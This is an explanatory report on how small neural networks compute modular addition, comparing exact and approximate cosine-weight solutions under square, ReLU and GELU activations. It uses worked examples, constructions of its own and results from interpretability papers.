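# How activation functions change exact solutions to modular addition

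## The task, the network and three meanings of "exact"

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, where p = 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally use modular addition as a test case because a small network can learn it almost perfectly, and the trained weights are close to cosine waves, regular enough to write down by hand. The neatest hand-written version works for neurons that square their input, but most trained networks use other functions, called ReLU and GELU. With those, the same cosine weights generally give the intended formula only approximately. The size of the gap, and whether it matters, depend largely on what "exact" means.

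### The network and its activation functions

The two inputs, a and b, each run from 0 to p − 1. The network receives each as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. For p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). In this encoding, 3 is as close to 0 as to 4, so all the arithmetic has to come from the weights. There are p² input pairs, 25 for p = 5 and 12,769 for p = 113, so anyone can test a trained network on every possible input.

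The network has one hidden layer. Hidden neuron i holds one weight U_ia for each possible first input and one weight V_ib for each possible second input. Because the inputs are one-hot, the neuron's summed input, or pre-activation, is just U_ia + V_ib. The neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to that sum, its activation function (act below), and passes the result on through an output weight W_ci for each candidate answer c. Adding up over the neurons gives the score for c, which the field calls a logit:

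f_c(a,b) = Σ_i W_ci · act(U_ia + V_ib)

The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), which studies this network with ReLU, fixes a tie-breaking rule in advance. Without such a rule, the correct answer's logit must be strictly higher than every other logit.

Three activation functions matter here. In the formula for GELU, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below x.

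| Activation | Formula | at 2 | at 1 | at −1 | at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | x² | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | 1.954 | 0.841 | −0.159 | −0.046 |

ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and GELU is roughly a ReLU with the corner rounded off.

The network needs a nonlinear function. Without one, every logit would be the sum of a part that depends on a and c and a part that depends on b and c. The logits of the right answers, added up over all p² pairs, would then equal the logits of the answers that are one too high, because each total contains every (a, c) part once and every (b, c) part once. The right answer therefore could not have the higher logit on every pair. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained this network with several activations and found that a purely linear one could hardly fit even the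 training examples. The S-shaped function tanh did badly on pairs held back from training, which they attribute to its having no x² term near zero. The square and ReLU both did well on held-back pairs, given a suitable amount of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

### Why cosine waves suit the task

The candidate c is right when s = a + b − c is a multiple of p and wrong otherwise, so the ideal logit is a function of s that is high at multiples of p and low everywhere else. For any whole-number frequency k, the cosine wave cos(2πks/p) has the same value at s and s + p, as arithmetic modulo p requires.

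If p is prime, one wave is enough to identify the correct answer. For p = 5 and k = 1, the values at s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. But the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one shrinks quickly as p grows. At p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong one scores 0.9985, so a small disturbance would reverse their order.

Adding waves of different frequencies widens the lead. For any odd p,

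Σ cos(2πks/p), over k = 1 to (p − 1)/2, equals (p − 1)/2 if s is 0 modulo p, and −1/2 otherwise.

In the first case, every term is 1. In the second, if k runs from 0 to p − 1, the angles are evenly spaced around the circle and their cosines add up to 0. The term for k = 0 is 1, so the remaining terms add up to −1. Frequencies k and p − k give equal cosines, so taking one term from each pair gives a sum of −1/2.

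With p = 5 there are two frequencies, and the sum uses cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809. At s = 0 the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. At s = 1 it is 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5. At s = 2 the two terms swap, so the sum is again −0.5, and it has the same value at s = 3 and s = 4. The right answer therefore scores 2.5 higher than every wrong one. In general the gap is p/2, which is 56.5 at p = 113. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, writes this sum as a modular delta function, which is 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere. To equal that function, the sum needs 1/2 added and then to be multiplied by 2/p, but neither step changes which candidate scores highest.

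What remains is to get a network to produce the wave. With w = 2πk/p, a standard identity gives

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) · sin(wc).

The output weights can supply the factors in c. The factors in a + b are harder to produce, because cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), which multiplies functions of a by functions of b. The pre-activation only adds a term that depends on a to one that depends on b, so any multiplication has to come from the activation function. The choice of function matters because (x + y)² contains the product 2xy, while max(0, x + y) contains no such term.

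### What researchers found in trained networks

Researchers discovered the waves in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer has layers like the one above, plus a step called attention, which mixes information between positions in the input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer ReLU transformer with 512 hidden neurons on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The network memorised those pairs early, but its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to near 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. They found that the trained network had periodic weights and used just five of the 56 possible frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In their account, the network turns a and b into sines and cosines, combines these into waves in a + b,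 and adds up the waves, which reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

A different procedure turned up the same year. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers with p = 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention held constant, which leaves in effect a plain ReLU network. They named the procedure of Nanda and colleagues the clock and the new one the pizza. For one frequency the logits are:

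- clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock and the pizza both first place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb. The clock adds the angles, which takes multiplication. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. That midpoint lies in the direction w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite, and doubling the angle gives w(a+b) either way. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which produces the extra factor. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the pizza's logits are all small.

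Zhong and colleagues showed that an absolute value is enough for the doubling, and two ReLUs can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Their worked example approximates cos 2t by |cos t| − |sin t|. The two are equal at t = 0 and at 45°, but at 22.5° the approximation gives 0.541 instead of 0.707.

It is debatable how different the two procedures are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts both under a single, more abstract scheme, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set of candidates and the groups together single one out. The two logit formulas still differ, though, and a claim of exactness has to refer to the formulas.

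### Three claims that share one word

Calling a solution to modular addition exact can mean three things. Exact output means that the logits equal a stated formula on every input. Exact classification means that the correct candidate has the highest logit on every input. An exact description means that the trained weights are the weights in the formula and that the network works the way the formula does.

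Exact output guarantees exact classification when the formula is largest at the right answer, as the clock and pizza formulas are with a single frequency if p is an odd prime. The pizza factor doesn't change which answer is largest, because it is the same for every c and never zero for odd p. But exact classification doesn't guarantee exact output, even for p = 5. The four absolute values in the example of Zhong and colleagues make eight ReLU neurons. The logits below, calculated by hand for this report and not taken from their paper, are for a = 3 and b = 4, with k = 1 unless stated.

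| Logits | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock formula | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Clock formula, k = 1 and k = 2 added | −0.500 | −0.500 | 2.000 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Pizza formula | −0.655 | 0.250 | 0.809 | 0.250 | −0.655 |
| Eight ReLU neurons | −0.519 | 0.176 | 0.628 | 0.212 | −0.497 |

The ReLU row differs from the pizza row by up to 0.18 and lacks the formula's symmetry, but candidate 2 still has the highest logit by a clear margin. The same check on the other sums shows that these eight neurons give the correct answer for all 25 pairs, although their logits only approximate the formula.

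The same thing can happen at any size. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) describes a network of 36p ReLU neurons that approximates the square with a chain of straight segments that stays within 1/49 of it. This changes each logit by at most 12p/49, a little under a quarter of p. With an exact square, the logits would be p for the right answer and 0 for the rest, so the right answer still has the highest logit after the approximation. Wang and colleagues prove a looser result, also about classification, for ReLU neurons whose cosine weights have random phases (a phase is the angle by which a wave is shifted). They show that the probability of a right answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

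A network can match a formula closely and still give wrong answers. Zhong and colleagues restricted the inputs of their constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits, against about 75% for the clock formula. Computed exactly, the pizza formula gives the right answer for every pair, but the network restricted to a single circle was right on only 32.8% of them. This is because its deviations from the formula were larger than the right answer's lead. At p = 59, one frequency gives the right answer a lead of at most 0.006, and about 0.00015 for the worst pairs, while the unexplained 1% of the variance corresponds to typical deviations of around 0.05. Accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles and to 100% with all six that Zhong and colleagues identified in the network's embedding.

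An exact description is the hardest of the three claims to support, and accuracy is poor evidence for it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks reach perfect accuracy as they grow wider, whether their weights are cosine waves or square waves, which jump between two values. Perfect accuracy therefore does not show which kind of weights a network has. The description has to be compared with the weights themselves, and it often fits them very well. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23 and report that fitted cosines match the learned weights almost perfectly. They call their work a "full mechanistic interpretation". However, their experiments mainly use ReLU, while their theory of how the neurons combine uses the square activation. Even for the square, they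 say only that the output approximates a "flawed indicator" of the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues report that a weighted sum of five clock waves explains 95% of the variance in their network's logits. When they replaced the logits with that sum, the loss (the error measure that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula therefore does the task better than the network it describes, and the remaining 5% doesn't seem to help the network. That 5% hardly matters for explaining how modular addition can work, but it is still part of what the network does. Later summaries tend to omit the figure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says simply that analysis of such networks "recovers the learned algorithm".

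Gromov's claim shows how easily these meanings can be confused. He gives explicit cosine weights for neurons that square their input, calls the solution approximate at finite width, and reports that training finds similar weights, "thereby establishing complete interpretability" of what the network learned. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that he showed only that each neuron's weights are roughly a wave of one frequency. A network with such weights could still combine them in some other way, so they think the claim needs much more validation. For ReLU networks, they propose treating the sum over neurons as an approximate integral.

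## Writing weights that are exact when neurons square their input

When neurons square their input, a few lines of trigonometry give the full sum over neurons, without an integral. The same calculation shows why Gromov's weights are only approximately right and which phases would make them exact.

### One squaring neuron produces nine waves

Gromov gives each neuron one frequency k and three phases. With w = 2πk/p, the neuron's weights are

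- cos(wa + α) for the first input,
- cos(wb + β) for the second input,
- cos(wc + γ) for the candidate answer c.

The frequency is simply the neuron's number in the list, so in a wide network each frequency comes up several times with different phases.

Write x for wa + α and y for wb + β. The pre-activation is cos x + cos y, and its square is

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

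The useful term is cos(x + y), a wave in a + b, which comes from the cross term 2 cos x cos y in the square. The other four terms are by-products of squaring.

The neuron then multiplies all five terms by its output weight. Multiplying two cosines gives half the cosine of the sum of their angles plus half the cosine of the difference, so every term except the constant splits in two, making nine waves in total. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) work through the same expansion in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, with the output phase γ set to α + β, as in the last column here.

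| Wave | Size | Phase it carries | Phase if γ = α + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| w(a+b−c) | ½ | α + β − γ | 0 |
| w(a+b+c) | ½ | α + β + γ | 2α + 2β |
| w(a−b−c) | ½ | α − β − γ | −2β |
| w(a−b+c) | ½ | α − β + γ | 2α |
| w(2a−c) | ¼ | 2α − γ | α − β |
| w(2a+c) | ¼ | 2α + γ | 3α + β |
| w(2b−c) | ¼ | 2β − γ | β − α |
| w(2b+c) | ¼ | 2β + γ | α + 3β |
| wc | 1 | γ | α + β |

Only the wave in the top row can peak at the right answer for every input. The wave in the bottom row is twice as large and doesn't depend on a or b, so it peaks at the same candidates whatever the sum.

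A single neuron therefore cannot compute modular addition by itself. Its squared pre-activation is a single non-negative number that only scales the neuron's fixed output wave. With all three phases at 0, that wave is highest at c = 0, so the neuron gives 0 the highest logit for every pair whose pre-activation is not exactly zero. Computing addition requires combining several neurons so that the top row adds up and the other eight rows cancel.

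### Why the output phase must be α + β

The top-row terms from different neurons reinforce each other if they all have the same phase, and their sum peaks at the correct answer if that phase is 0. Setting γ = α + β, up to a multiple of 2π, in every neuron meets both conditions. The answer wave is then cos(w(a+b−c)) for any α and β, and m neurons with the same frequency produce m/2 times that wave.

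If every neuron instead misses the condition by the same angle, the answer wave shifts. With p = 5, k = 1 and a miss of 72°, it becomes cos(w(a+b+1−c)), which peaks one place too high on every input. If the misses vary randomly between neurons, the answer waves also largely cancel each other.

Trained networks come close to satisfying the condition. Gromov trained squaring neurons with p = 97 and found that α + β − γ clustered tightly around 0, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The relation also appears with ReLU. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks with some training labels deliberately corrupted. In a network of 1,025 neurons with 30% of the labels wrong, they kept only each neuron's dominant frequency, and the remaining phases approximately satisfied the condition. When they replaced ReLU with the square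 after training, without changing the weights, accuracy on held-back pairs stayed the same or improved.

### Random phases give only an approximation

The phase condition fixes the phase of the answer wave but not the phases of the other eight. Gromov draws α and β at random, which gives each unwanted wave a random phase, so the unwanted waves mostly cancel when there are many neurons. A wide enough network can reach any desired accuracy, but, as Gromov notes, the solution remains approximate. Doshi and colleagues give the remaining error as order 1/√N for N neurons.

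We calculated for this report that, with one frequency, the unwanted waves from m neurons with random phases typically add up to about √m at a given a, b and c, while the answer wave peaks at m/2. The unwanted part is therefore about 2/√m of the peak, which is about half with 16 neurons and a tenth with 400.

Later work often describes these weights as exact, and so does Gromov, who calls the solution approximate but a few pages later refers to the same weights as "the exact solution". *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) credits him with weights that have 100% accuracy, which means that the network classifies every input correctly, even if its outputs aren't exact. For its own generalisation, the paper adds that the network must be wide enough. Liu and Lu go further, writing down cosine weights with γ = α + β, calling the solution exact for the square, and stating that it "will achieve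 100% accuracy on all the clean samples". This is true of the particular optimal network whose form they are describing, but the form alone doesn't guarantee it.

A small counterexample, again this report's own, uses p = 5 and two neurons, one for each frequency, with all phases at 0. Both neurons satisfy the phase condition, and together they cover every frequency. But each neuron's output wave is highest at c = 0, so the network predicts 0 for all 25 pairs and is right on five of them.

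### The exact network of Morwani and colleagues

Exact output takes phases that someone has chosen. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, give such a choice, using an old way to multiply with squares:

(u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv.

Two neurons can compute this difference. One has input weights u and v and output weight t, and the other has input weights u and −v and output weight −t. Their outputs sum to exactly 4uvt. Flipping the sign of a cosine shifts its phase by 180°, so if one neuron satisfies the phase condition, the other does too.

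The answer wave expands into four such triple products:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos wa · cos wb · cos wc − sin wa · sin wb · cos wc + sin wa · cos wb · sin wc + cos wa · sin wb · sin wc.

Two neurons for each product make eight neurons per frequency, and their outputs sum to exactly 4 cos(w(a+b−c)). Covering all (p − 1)/2 frequencies takes 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 16 for p = 5 and 448 for p = 113. The last line of the published derivation gives the wrong answers a value of 0, but the sum of cosines is −½ for each of them. This error doesn't affect the argument, which only requires all wrong answers to have the same value.

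This network is one step in proving a theorem about which weights are best. The margin of a network is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, taken on the input where that lead is smallest. Since doubling every weight multiplies the margin by eight, a fair comparison has to fix the overall size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues take the length of each neuron's full list of weights, cube it, add up the cubes and take the cube root, a measure they call the L2,3 norm. With that norm held at 1, squaring neurons and at least 4(p − 1) of them, they prove for any prime p above 2 that

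- the largest possible margin is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),
- in any network that reaches it, every active neuron has cosine weights of a single frequency with γ = α + β,
- such a network uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

The proof first averages one neuron's contribution to the lead over all inputs. This average is a sum over frequencies, and each term contains the factor cos(α + β − γ), which is largest when the phase condition holds. Using a single frequency per neuron is best because a neuron's output is cubic in its weights, while the budget counts their squares. A frequency given half the budget therefore produces only about 35% of the effect, and two frequencies sharing one neuron achieve about 71% of what one would. The eight-neuron construction then combines such neurons so that every input has the same lead, which extends the result from the average to the worst case.

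The theorem's conditions on frequencies and phases are necessary for an optimal network but not sufficient, since the two-neuron network above meets all of them and cannot add. A network can also be accurate without cosine weights. Morwani and colleagues give another exact network that works as a lookup table. It assigns two neurons to each pair (a, b), uses the difference of squares to detect that pair, and raises the logit of the stored answer. This takes 2p² neurons, or 25,538 for p = 113, and would work just as well for a table of random answers. The lookup network's margin is smaller than that of the optimal cosine network.

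Morwani and colleagues connect the maximum margin to training through an earlier result by Wei and colleagues, which shows that as a penalty on weight size shrinks to zero, the margin of the best possible weights under that penalty approaches the maximum. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds those weights. In Morwani and colleagues' experiment with p = 71 and 500 squaring neurons, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency. Neurons in a ReLU network trained with an ordinary penalty were less concentrated on one frequency, with the strongest holding roughly 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights.

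### Three shared phases leave false peaks

Eight neurons per frequency are enough, but the table of nine waves suggests that fewer might work. The two constructions below were worked out for this report, not taken from these papers.

The waves from m neurons with phases 0, t, 2t and so on up to (m − 1)t add up to zero if mt is a whole number of full turns and t is not. This is because the phases are then spread evenly around the circle. So we only need to check how far each leftover phase in the table advances from one neuron to the next.

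Start with the case in which both inputs have the same phase, α = β = φ, as they must if the network uses the same weights for both inputs. Take three neurons with φ = 0°, 120° and 240°, and output phases 2φ. The leftover phases 2α, −2β, α + β, 2α + 2β, 3α + β and α + 3β all advance by 120° or 240°, so those six waves cancel. But α − β is 0 for every neuron, and the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c survive along with the answer wave. The total is

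3 · [½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))] = 3 cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The right-hand side is three times the pizza formula with its extra factor squared. For one frequency, the correct answer still ranks first despite this factor, as it does in the pizza formula.

Summing over all frequencies turns each of the three waves into a spike. The spike at the correct answer, c = a + b, is the tallest, and those at c = 2a and c = 2b are half as high above the floor. For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the correct answer is 2 and the false peaks are at 1 and 3. The false peaks arise because squaring produces terms for a + a and b + b as well as a + b. All three terms carry the phase 2φ, so an output weight tuned to one also picks up the others. As long as the two inputs share their phases and γ = 2φ, no choice of φ removes the false peaks.

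The network still classifies every pair correctly, with half as many neurons as the construction below. But the false peaks reduce its lead, so for the same L2,3 norm, its smallest lead is half the maximum in the theorem.

### Six phase pairs give the exact formula

The remedy is to let the two inputs' phases advance at different rates. For j = 0 to 5, the phases are α = 2πj/6 and β = 8πj/6. Each step in j raises α by 60°, β by 240°, and the output phase α + β by 300°. The leftover phases then advance as follows.

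| Leftover phase | Three shared phases | Six phase pairs |
|---|---|---|
| α + β | 240° | 300° |
| α − β | 0° (survives) | 180° |
| 3α + β | 120° | 60° |
| α + 3β | 120° | 60° |
| 2α + 2β | 120° | 240° |
| 2α | 240° | 120° |
| −2β | 120° | 240° |

All steps are given with full turns removed, and the phase β − α behaves like α − β. Every step in the last column is a multiple of 60° and none is a full turn, so all eight unwanted waves cancel when summed over the six neurons. This leaves 3 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is three times the clock formula.

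The arithmetic is short enough to follow through once. For p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, the six neurons contribute these amounts to the logit of the right answer, c = 2:

| j | α | β | Output phase | Pre-activation | Square | Output weight at c = 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° | −0.500 | 0.250 | −0.809 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 60° | 240° | 300° | −0.874 | 0.763 | 0.105 | 0.080 |
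| 2 | 120° | 120° | 240° | 1.583 | 2.505 | 0.914 | 2.288 |
| 3 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 1.118 | 1.250 | 0.809 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 240° | 240° | 120° | −1.083 | 1.172 | −0.105 | −0.123 |
| 5 | 300° | 120° | 60° | −0.244 | 0.060 | −0.914 | −0.055 |

The contributions add up to 3, apart from rounding, as the formula requires. No single neuron computes the answer wave, and three of the six lower the right answer's logit.

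In the table, neurons 0 and 3 have the same β, while their α values differ by 180°, as do their output phases. Together they therefore compute a difference of squares, which gives a triple product of the kind Morwani and colleagues use. The same is true of neurons 1 and 4, and of 2 and 5. Three such products with suitable phases replace the four in the textbook expansion.

Six more neurons handle k = 2, which makes 12 in all for p = 5. The right answer then has logit 3 × 2 = 6 and every wrong one has 3 × (−½) = −1.5, for all 25 pairs. For a = 3 and b = 4, the three constructions compare like this:

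| Construction, p = 5 | Neurons | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three shared phases | 6 | −1.5 | 0.375 | 2.25 | 0.375 | −1.5 |
| Six phase pairs | 12 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Morwani and colleagues | 16 | −2 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −2 |

After rescaling to norm 1, the six-pair network has exactly the maximum margin in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, but with 3(p − 1) neurons instead of 4(p − 1), so their width is sufficient but not necessary. If both phases advance in equal steps around the circle, six neurons per frequency is the fewest possible, because fewer always leave some unwanted wave uncancelled. With five, making β advance 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times as fast as α keeps −2β, α − β, 3α + β, α + 3β or α + β, respectively, at 0 modulo 2π for every neuron. Irregular phases, or neurons with weights of different sizes, might allow fewer than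 six.

Chosen phases may also explain part of the benefit of training. Gromov found that trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than his random-phase weights did. He attributes this to the optimiser tuning individual phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better.

### Why the number per frequency doesn't grow with p

The cancellation does not depend on p. In each unwanted wave, the inputs, the candidate and the frequency combine into one angle shared by all neurons of that frequency. Only the leftover phase differs between neurons, and it depends only on α and β. If the leftover phases are spread evenly around the circle, the waves cancel for any value of the shared angle, and so for any a, b, c, k and p. The number of waves also doesn't grow with p, because the waves come from expanding a square.

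The total width grows with p if the network uses every frequency. At p = 113, six neurons for each frequency make 336, and the right answer leads by 3p/2 = 169.5. But one frequency is enough when p is an odd prime, so six squaring neurons can add modulo any such p without error. With one frequency, the lead is much smaller, at most 3(1 − cos(2π/p)), which is about 0.005 at p = 113.

The number of neurons needed per frequency depends on how many numbers the network adds. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* extends Gromov's weights to sums of S numbers by raising the pre-activation to the power S, since multiplying S cosines takes a term of that degree. The expansion then contains many more unwanted waves, called cross-terms. In tests with random phases and p = 23, the width needed for high accuracy rose exponentially with S, which the paper attributes to exponential growth in the number of cross-terms.

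## Replacing the square: what each activation contributes on average

The constructions so far depend on expanding a square. ReLU has no such expansion, yet Gromov reports that his cosine weights also work with ReLU and other activations, although the network then needs more neurons to reach 100% accuracy. Averaging a neuron's output over all possible phases shows why. This phase average is each neuron's average contribution in a very wide network with random phases. For any activation, it equals the clock formula times a constant, and only the constant depends on the activation.

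### The same wave for every activation

We keep the weights of the previous section, with output phase α + β, and draw α and β independently and uniformly from the full circle. As before, x = wa + α and y = wb + β. Adding a fixed angle to a uniform one leaves it uniform, so x and y are also independent and uniform for any a and b. The pre-activation is cos x + cos y, and the output weight, cos(wc + α + β), equals cos(x + y − ws), where s = a + b − c.

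The neuron therefore adds this to the logit of c:

act(cos x + cos y) · [cos(x + y) · cos(ws) + sin(x + y) · sin(ws)].

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in cos(ws) and sin(ws), which don't depend on the phases. Averaging over the phases leaves a constant times cos(ws) plus another constant times sin(ws).

The second constant is always zero. For every pair of angles x and y, the pair −x and −y is equally likely. Flipping both signs leaves the two cosines, and therefore the pre-activation, unchanged, but reverses the sign of sin(x + y). For example, at x = 40° and y = 70°, the pre-activation is 0.766 + 0.342 = 1.108 and sin(x + y) is 0.940. At −40° and −70°, the pre-activation is again 1.108, but the sine is −0.940. Both sines are multiplied by the activation's value at 1.108, so the two products cancel whatever that value is.

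What remains is

phase average = C · cos(w(a+b−c)), where C is the average of act(cos x + cos y) · cos(x + y).

This holds for every a, b, c, k and p, and for any activation, as long as the two phases are independent. If both inputs share one phase, the average also depends on a − b.

All frequencies have the same C, so summing over them gives a spike at the right answer, as with the square, though its height may differ. If C is negative, the right answer gets the lowest logit, but reversing the sign of every output weight would fix this. The solution fails only when C = 0, because the average then contains no information about the answer.

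### Why only the even part counts

A second symmetry shows which activations have C = 0. Adding 180° to both x and y changes the sign of both cosines, so the pre-activation goes from z to −z. The sum x + y increases by 360°, so cos(x + y) stays the same. In the example, the angles become 220° and 250°, the pre-activation becomes −1.108, and cos(x + y) is still −0.342.

The activation's values at z and −z therefore enter the average with equal weight, so C depends only on their mean, (act(z) + act(−z))/2. This mean is the even part of the activation, which is unchanged when its input changes sign. The odd part changes sign with its input and averages to zero. Odd functions such as z, z³, tanh and sine have no even part, so their average is zero.

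ReLU is the sum of an odd part, z/2, and an even part, |z|/2. He et al. split it in the same way and note that the linear part cancels across neurons when their phases are symmetric. On average, then, a ReLU neuron in this network contributes |z|/2.

### The constants for the square and ReLU

For the square, the constant C follows from the five terms of the expansion in the previous section. Multiplying each term by cos(x + y) and averaging gives zero for all of them except cos(x + y), which becomes cos²(x + y) and averages ½. So C = ½, which matches the m/2 that m squaring neurons contributed in that section.

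Wang and colleagues calculate the constant for ReLU, from which they also derive a bound on the width that random phases need. They replace x and y by half their sum, u = (x + y)/2, and half their difference, v = (x − y)/2. The pre-activation is then a product, 2 cos u cos v, and the average splits into two steps:

1. Hold u fixed and average over v. As v varies, the pre-activation is a cosine wave of height 2|cos u|. ReLU keeps its positive half, which averages 1/π of the height, or 2|cos u|/π.
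2. Multiply by cos(x + y) = cos 2u and average over u. The average of |cos u| · cos 2u is 2/(3π).

Together these give C = 4/(3π²), about 0.135. The absolute value has twice that, 8/(3π²), or about 0.270.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* gives the same constant for ReLU, 0.1351. It also considers square-wave input weights, the shape it finds in its trained ReLU networks, which raise the constant to 0.2026. Both symmetries also hold for square waves, so the average is still an exact multiple of the clock formula as long as the output weights are cosines.

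The table adds some other activations. Apart from the constant for ReLU, its values were calculated for this report.

| Activation | Even part | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | z² | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| ReLU | half the absolute value of z | 4/(3π²) | 0.135 |
| Absolute value of z | itself | 8/(3π²) | 0.270 |
| Absolute value of z³ | itself | 128/(15π²) | 0.865 |
| z⁴ | z⁴ | 3/2 | 1.500 |
| z + az² | az² | a/2 | depends on a |
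| e^z | (e^z + e^(−z))/2 | no simple form | 0.319 |
| GELU | z · erf(z/√2)/2 | no simple form | 0.133 |
| z, z³, tanh z, sin z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How many neurons a network needs depends on the size of the constant C relative to the unwanted waves. Doubling the output weights doubles both for any activation, so a larger C doesn't by itself make an activation better at the task.

### GELU changes character with the size of the weights

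GELU is z · Φ(z). Because Φ(z) and Φ(−z) add up to 1, its odd part is z/2, the same as ReLU's. Its even part is z · erf(z/√2)/2, where erf is the error function. For positive z, erf(z/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −z and z.

Near zero this probability is roughly 0.8z, so the even part is close to z²/√(2π), or about 0.4z². For large z the probability is almost 1, so the even part is close to |z|/2. At z = 0.5, GELU's even part is 0.096, while z²/√(2π) is 0.100 and |z|/2 is 0.25. At z = 3, GELU's even part is 1.496, while z²/√(2π) is 3.59 and |z|/2 is 1.5.

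So whether GELU behaves like a square or like a ReLU depends on how large the pre-activations are, and therefore on the size of the input weights. If the input cosines have height A instead of 1, the constant for the square grows as A² and the constant for ReLU as A. GELU follows the first pattern for small weights and the second for large ones. These values are again the report's own:

| Height A of the input cosines | C for GELU | C for z²/√(2π) | C for ReLU |
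|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0135 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.199 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.798 | 0.270 |

When the cosines have height 1, as in Gromov's formula, GELU's constant is within 2% of ReLU's. At height 2 it is about 7% larger, even though GELU's even part is never larger than ReLU's. GELU's even part is smaller mostly at pre-activations close to zero, where cos(x + y) tends to be negative. Contributions from there count against the right answer, so shrinking them raises the average. As the height increases further, the ratio of the two constants returns to 1.

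In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with p = 97 and 256 neurons have input weights with a typical height of about 0.45. At that height, GELU's constant is 9% below the scaled square's and 40% below ReLU's, so if GELU networks learn weights of a similar size, they behave more like the square than like ReLU.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the square part also guides training. They trained a GELU network with p = 7 and 50 neurons on all input pairs, then trained it again from the same starting weights with simplified updates that kept only the leading effect of GELU's z² term. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those settled on the same frequency in both versions. The test is small, and the simplification assumes small weights, but GELU's linear term evidently had little effect on which frequencies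 became dominant.

### Swapping the activation of a trained network

The phase average describes ideal weights. To test whether trained weights behave the same way, He and colleagues took their 512-neuron ReLU network for p = 23, trained on all 529 pairs, and replaced ReLU with other functions at test time, without retraining.

| Activation at test time | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as trained | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.000 |
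| Absolute value of z | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| z² | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| z⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.000 |
| z⁸ | 0.051 | 1.000 |
| log(1 + e^(2z)) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.000 |
| e^z | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.000 |
| z | 4.246 | 0.041 |
| z³ | 3.891 | 0.036 |

Every function with an even part kept perfect accuracy, including the exponential and log(1 + e^(2z)), which also have odd parts. The accuracy of the two purely odd functions fell to chance, 1/23 or 0.043. Their losses were higher than 3.14, the loss of a network that gives all 23 answers the same probability. Liu and Lu's replacement of the square with ReLU fits this pattern.

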